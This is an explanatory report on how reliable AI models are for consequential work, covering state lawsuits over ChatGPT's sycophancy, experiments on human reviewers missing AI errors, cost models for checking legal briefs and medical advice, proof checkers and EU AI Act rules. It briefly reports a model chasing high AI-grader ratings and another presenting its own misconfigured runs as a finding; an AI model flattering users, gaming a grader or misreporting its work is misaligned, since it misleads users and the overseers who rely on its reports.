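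The states suing OpenAI cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users, increase the time they spent with the models and make them dependent. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people planning suicide or violence. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa's complaint describes the chatbot as pretending to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people.

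*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August. The company also told Levy that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. An average is weak evidence here because the allegations concern the small number of people who use ChatGPT heavily while in distress.

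Florida, which sued in June, went further and described sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land. OpenAI has said that the flattery in its April 2025 update was an unintended result of changes to the model's training. Florida's complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Sycophancy could explain that ratio, but so could users mostly asking questions whose correct answer is yes.

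Companies besides OpenAI are also under scrutiny. In a December 2025 letter, available from the Iowa Attorney General, a group of attorneys general warned 13 companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, about sycophantic and delusional outputs.

The courts may never decide how much harm sycophancy does. The states are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, so the central question is whether OpenAI misled people about its product. Proving that a chatbot's agreement caused a particular injury would require showing what the user would have done otherwise. Flattery is also harder to establish than an invented citation, which anyone can look up, because the only evidence is a conversation that the two sides can interpret differently. This is probably why nobody has a database of sycophancy cases to compare with Charlotin's.

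### How well people catch errors

Most of the people in these incidents were supposed to check the output, and controlled experiments suggest that failures like theirs are common. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages using AI drafts. The researchers had planted errors in four of the 18 drafts. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

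Experience helps less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The table shows how often they chose the right category.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

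The three groups were almost indistinguishable when the suggestions were good. A hospital that audited its radiologists only while the software was working well could not tell which of them were able to catch the software's mistakes.

The tool in that experiment classified images, but the same weakness appears when people read a language model's text. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) asked 80 online workers to judge factual claims with help from either ChatGPT's explanations or Wikipedia passages. Workers using the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Having ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but workers then did no better than with the passages alone.

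Explanations from the system being checked are therefore a poor safeguard. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. Suggestions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the suggestions came with a picture of which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without help, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

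An explanation is more useful when it makes the answer quicker to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI system's help. They caught more of its mistakes when the mazes were hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. In a legal brief, the equivalent would be to put the supporting passage from the judgment beside each claim, copied from the court's own text so that the model can't misquote it.

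The order of work matters too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the system made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing its advice. Participants liked these designs least, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. In the Kenyan clinics, the clinician likewise made a decision before the tool commented on it. A lawyer who asks for a finished brief and then reads it through sees the tool's answer first.

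People are worse at finding rare things, so a reviewer may catch a much smaller share of a good model's errors than of a poor one's. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They still missed fewer tools in total, about 3 per 1,000 images instead of 35, so rarer errors are still an improvement.

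## Which consequential tasks can be given to these models, and with what checks?

A task is suitable for a model if the benefit of correct outputs exceeds the harm from wrong ones plus the time and money spent on checking, and if the existing way of doing the task is no better. The error rate alone isn't enough to decide this. An organisation might accept one wrong answer in a hundred from a tool that suggests holiday reading, but not from one that suggests drug doses.

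For a single output, the calculation is

net value = value of a right output − (residual error rate × cost of an error) − cost of producing and checking the output

The damage from an error includes the lost value of the right output and any harm to people outside the organisation. The existing process needs the same calculation, because people make mistakes too. If nobody does the work now, using a model should be compared with leaving the work undone.

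### A legal brief with checkable citations

Suppose a law firm needs a brief with 30 citations. (These numbers are invented.) A lawyer working without AI takes 20 hours at $200 an hour, and 1% of the resulting briefs contain a serious citation error. A model's draft costs $50 and needs four hours of editing, and each citation has a 2% chance of being fictitious or failing to support the claim. A brief with at least one such error costs the firm and its client $20,000.

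The lawyer could read through the draft, which takes an hour and catches a third of the errors, about the share doctors caught in the experiment with AI-drafted messages. The lawyer could instead open every source to find the supporting passage, which takes five hours and catches 95% of the errors. The finished brief has the same value however the firm produces it, so the table compares only costs.

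| | Production and checking | Briefs with an error | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer without AI | $4,000 | 1% | $200 | $4,200 |
| Model, edited but not checked | $850 | 45% | $9,090 | $9,940 |
| Model, draft read through | $1,050 | 33% | $6,630 | $7,680 |
| Model, every source opened | $1,850 | 3% | $590 | $2,440 |

Without a check, the model costs the firm more than twice as much as the lawyer, even though 98% of its citations are good. With a thorough check, it is by far the cheapest option. The firm could save more by having software look up the citations first, so that the lawyer doesn't spend ten minutes searching for a case that doesn't exist.

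But the cheapest option still produces three times as many faulty briefs as the lawyer. If an error cost more than about $110,000, for instance because the client would lose a house, the lawyer's own brief would be the better choice. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in briefs on obscure subjects, fewer briefs will be faulty, but the faulty ones may each contain several errors.

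Checking citations does not reveal what the brief leaves out. The lawyer has to tell the model which side the brief is for, so the draft will favour helpful cases and may omit a precedent that defeats the argument. Asking for the other side's strongest argument in a new conversation would expose some of these gaps.

### Medical advice whose errors stay hidden

A clinic might let patients ask a model whether a symptom needs a doctor's attention. In this example, again with invented numbers, right advice is worth $60, wrong advice costs $5,000 on average, and the model costs $1 per question. The clinic's nurses cost $25 per question and are wrong 0.5% of the time, so their net value is $10 per question. The model does better than the nurses only if it is wrong on fewer than 0.98% of questions.

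The clinic may never find out whether it is. A patient who is wrongly told that a mole is harmless may go to another doctor a year later, or die without anyone connecting the death to the answer. The table shows what happens if the clinic learns of only one error in ten.

| True error rate | True net value per question | Error rate in the clinic's records | Net value according to those records |
|---|---|---|---|
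| 0.5% | $34 | 0.05% | $56.50 |
| 1% | $9 | 0.1% | $54 |
| 2% | −$41 | 0.2% | $49 |

With a true error rate of 2%, the clinic would lose $41 per question while recording a gain of $49. Patients' ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

To learn the true error rate, the clinic could draw a random sample of answers, have doctors judge them without knowing whether a nurse or the model wrote them, and contact the patients some months later. If 10 of 500 sampled answers from the model were wrong, its true error rate would probably be between about 1% and 4%, which is enough to reject the model in favour of the nurses.

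The sample has to include patients who state a wrong opinion. Suppose the model errs on 0.5% of neutral questions, but on 20% of questions from patients who say they are sure a serious symptom is harmless. If one patient in ten does this, the overall error rate is 2.45% and the clinic loses $63.50 per question. If the clinic had tested only neutral questions, it would have expected to gain $34 per question.

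It would be safer for a nurse to decide first and the model to comment afterwards, as in the Kenyan clinics. The clinic would save less money, but a wrong comment could do harm only if it changed a trained nurse's mind.

### How many cases a test needs

Testing can rule out a bad model quickly, but showing that an error rate is very low takes many cases. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of getting *n* cases in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, after *n* cases with no errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

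A pilot of 30 cases with no errors therefore supports only an error rate below about 10%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 300 cases without an error, and a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000. The clinic would need about 305 correct answers in a row to be confident that the model beats its nurses. If a doctor charged $100 to assess each answer, evidence for a rate below 0.1% would cost $300,000.

A tester who finds one mistake in 3,000 cases can conclude only that the error rate is below about 0.16%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 4,700 cases with only one mistake.

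These limits also assume that the assessor notices every error. If assessors miss half of them, 3,000 apparently correct cases support only the claim that the error rate is below 0.2%. The limits apply to the mix of cases as a whole. If 5% of the cases concern children, those 150 cases support only an error rate below 2% for children. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the count of cases has to restart from zero.

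Showing that a model is unsuitable costs much less than showing that it is suitable. If its true error rate is 2%, a test of 150 cases has a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. An organisation can start with a few hundred difficult cases and pay for thousands only if the model does well on those.

### Errors in long tasks

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and one failure spoils the result, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). To succeed 95% of the time, the model would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

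Errors also add up in short tasks. One test in the Artificial Analysis Decision Index requires 15 answers about each résumé, invoice or research paper and scores them together as one decision. If each answer had a 99% chance of being right and errors were independent, only 86% of documents would be free of mistakes.

Checking during the task helps. If a check after each step caught nine out of ten errors and the model then corrected them, the failure rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the 50-step task would succeed 95% of the time. Mistakes can be harder to find at the end, because later steps may have built on them.

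On Humanity's First Exam, the test of elementary questions, the five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all sixteen answers to a group of similar questions had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. A buyer who compared only the single-try scores might think the two models were nearly interchangeable.

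Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again and comparing the answers can help only with the second half.

A different model may not help much either, because models often fail on the same question. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while mostly getting the other three right. People, by contrast, tended to do worst on the types of question that models did best on (a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 types). For example, people did well at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest areas, but poorly at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

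The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. Still, that order suggests a sensible division of work. A clerk could check the figures a model has read from a scanned form, and a model could check the clerk's reasoning about them.

People also get some of these questions wrong. Human volunteers' single answers were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that made it into the exam, below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so they have no human score on the stricter measure.

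Lowering a model's reasoning effort to save money can undo much of this reliability. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions but barely changed on visual ones.

### An unreliable generator with a reliable checker

Mathematics is the clearest case of getting reliable results from models that make mistakes. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks whether every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The program rejects the proof if any step fails, however persuasive the proof sounds.

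The model can then be wrong most of the time without doing harm. If only 1% of its attempts at a proof are right, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds, and the program will identify it. The 495 or so failures use computing time but don't mislead anyone.

AI companies used this method for major results in 2026. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new AI redid the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in machine-checkable form in 30 hours. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. OpenAI's models produced a formal proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the formal version while the company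 still had not released the 1,147-page written proof.

The program confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. That is a much smaller job than reading a thousand pages, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof.

The method depends on a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. If the same model, which is right on 1% of attempts, is paired with a checker that accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, then 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones pass out of 10,000 attempts. About half of what the user receives is wrong, and more attempts don't improve that proportion.

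The result may be worse if the checker is another language model, because training can teach a model to produce whatever the grader rates highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing high ratings from an AI grader, which may not match what the user wants. This is an impression from use, not an experiment, but it fits the evidence that optimising for a flawed reward can amplify the flaw.

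Most consequential work has a reliable checker for some of its parts and none for the rest:

| Task | What software or records can confirm | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal brief | A case exists and contains the quoted words | The case supports the argument, and the brief omits nothing important |
| Computer program | The program passes its tests | The tests cover what users need |
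| Medical advice | A dose is within the published range | The diagnosis fits this patient |
| Decision on a welfare claim | Dates and sums match the file | The claimant's account is credible |
| Feedback on an essay | The references exist | The praise is deserved |

An organisation can often move work from the right-hand column to the left by changing what it asks for. If it asks for the exact passage that supports each claim, rather than a summary of the law, a text search can confirm that the passage exists. This works better against fabrication than against sycophancy, because flattery mostly falls in the right-hand column.

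### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Where no reliable checker exists, a model's confidence can serve as a weaker one. The organisation lets the model answer when it is confident enough and sends other cases to a person. The model should answer alone only if

(1 − *p*) × cost of an error < cost of the person's work + the person's error rate × cost of an error

where *p* is the model's chance of being right. With the clinic's numbers, a nurse's answer costs $25 plus another $25 in expected errors, so the model should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. For questions about opening hours, where an error might cost $200, a confidence of 87% would be enough.

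Artificial Analysis scores models on how useful their confidence is for this purpose. Its score for each question is

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

where *p* is the probability the model gives its chosen answer and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 99.5 and a wrong one scores 9.5, while a wrong answer with 50% confidence scores 37.5. The result equals the average payoff over every possible cut-off between answering and passing the question on.

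Each company sets its own cut-off for how confident a model must be before it relies on an answer, so good average performance may not help it. A clinic with a cut-off of 99%, for example, needs to know how often answers above that level are right. It would need about 300 such answers without an error to support a claim that they are right at least 99% of the time.

Artificial Analysis also tests whether a model's choice stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. An organisation can run a similar test on live cases and have a person handle any case where the model's choice changes. This catches unstable answers but not mistakes the model makes every time.

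### Where the best models still fall short

High scores on standard tests don't guarantee work that an employer would accept. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability.

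*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of tests, which covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to a person's work. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment.

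In a failure especially relevant to research, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A check for invented facts wouldn't catch this error, because every number in such a report could be genuine, so someone would have to ask why so many runs returned no answer.

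A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model saves 65% of the work, since the criteria it fails may be the hardest ones, and a person has to find the faults before fixing them. If an employee would take ten hours to do a task alone and takes seven to repair a model's attempt, the model saves three hours, but if the repair takes twelve, using the model adds two.

Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from its test and now partly automates it, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try. The choice makes sense because an employee can see most faults in a simple chart at a glance and easily replace a bad one.

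Models are improving rapidly at freelance work, though from a low starting point. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the test first appeared. An organisation that rejects a model for a task this year should therefore expect to test newer ones.

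Ethan Mollick, who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. Epoch's example of the misread experiment supports this. But other leading models still guess on more than half of the hard factual questions they can't answer, so it is too early to drop the checks for fabrication.

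### How cautious should an organisation be?

Some organisations will want to use a model wherever its measured error rate makes it better on balance than the alternative. Regulators treat drugs in much the same way, since a drug can be worth taking even if it does some harm. The case for this policy is strongest where people have little access to help. In the clinic example, a model that errs on 1% of questions is slightly worse than the nurses but better than no advice. But the policy depends on an error rate that the organisation may not be able to measure, or that may be out of date.

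Restricting models to tasks with a reliable checker avoids that difficulty. A proof checker gives the same protection whichever model wrote the proof, including after a model update. But a strict version of this policy would have ruled out the Kenyan clinics' tool, which reduced clinicians' errors even though no software could confirm its comments.

Models should arguably also be kept out of some decisions however accurate they become, such as whether to imprison a defendant or take a child from its parents. A model's average accuracy doesn't show who bears its errors, and money can't make up for some of them. The person affected can also reasonably expect an explanation from someone who made the decision and can answer for it, and an official who merely signs a model's recommendation can't give one.

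But judges and social workers also make serious errors, and excluding models altogether would give up a way to catch some of them. The objection is much stronger against letting a model decide than against letting it check a decision that an official has already written. Even then, the model may just add reasons for the official's view, so it would need to read the case file before reading the decision.

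The best policy depends on how errors can be discovered. Even a mediocre model can be used widely if its output can be reliably checked. Without such a check, an organisation can reasonably base deployment on measured error rates if it can sample its cases and find out what happened. Where errors would stay hidden or nobody could repair them, a person should decide first and use the model only to critique that decision.

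### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so what counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and on technical standards.

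Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are sensible, but the experiments with radiologists and doctors suggest that trained overseers will still miss many errors.

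Neither article mentions sycophancy. A provider could measure accuracy on neutral questions and report a figure that wouldn't hold for users who state a wrong opinion.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the original date was 2 August 2026.
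- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Under the Act, a private law firm's drafting tool is not high-risk, though a system that helps a court research and interpret the law is. The clinic's adviser could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device or sorts emergency patients. A company that adapts a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose can take on a provider's duties, so it can't assume that the chatbot's developer has met them.

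### Using a model without inviting flattery

The simplest protection against sycophancy is to ask the question before revealing the preferred answer. Suppose a manager must choose between two suppliers and is right about such choices 70% of the time, while the model is right 90% of the time when it doesn't know the manager's view. If their mistakes are independent and they reach the same answer, that answer is right about 95% of the time. Now suppose the manager states a preference first, and the model agrees 95% of the time when the manager is right and 60% of the time when the manager is wrong. Agreement then means that the answer is right only 79% of the time. (These numbers are also invented.)

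Users who leave their opinion out of a prompt should still include the evidence. A patient should report that a rash appeared two days after starting a new drug, but can leave out the belief that the drug is harmless. A company can build this into a form, with one box for facts and another for the user's view, and send the model only the facts. It should keep the user's view for the person who reviews the answer, in case it contains a fact the model should have been given.

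People who want feedback on their own work can present it as a stranger's and set the criteria before asking for a verdict. Better still, they can submit it with one or two comparable pieces, all unlabelled, and ask for a ranking, since a model can praise every piece but can't rank them all first. Repeating the request with the pieces in a different order will show whether position affected the result.

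For a personal dispute, changing "I" to "person A" isn't enough, as ELEPHANT showed with GPT-4o, because the model still reads only one side of the story. The user should include the other person's messages where possible and ask the model what that person would say is missing.

When a model changes its answer after an objection, the change is useful only if it comes with a reason that the user can confirm elsewhere. Repeating the objection more firmly until the model agrees adds no evidence. Someone who has argued with a model for several turns should take the question to a new conversation, with memory off, and give both answers without saying which one they favour.

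An organisation should test for sycophancy with its own cases before it relies on a model's advice. It can take 200 past decisions with known outcomes and submit each one three times, once with no opinion, once with a correct opinion and once with a wrong one. The second set shows whether the model accepts good corrections, and the third shows how often it gives way to wrong opinions. The staff who choose the model should see both results before they see any satisfaction scores.
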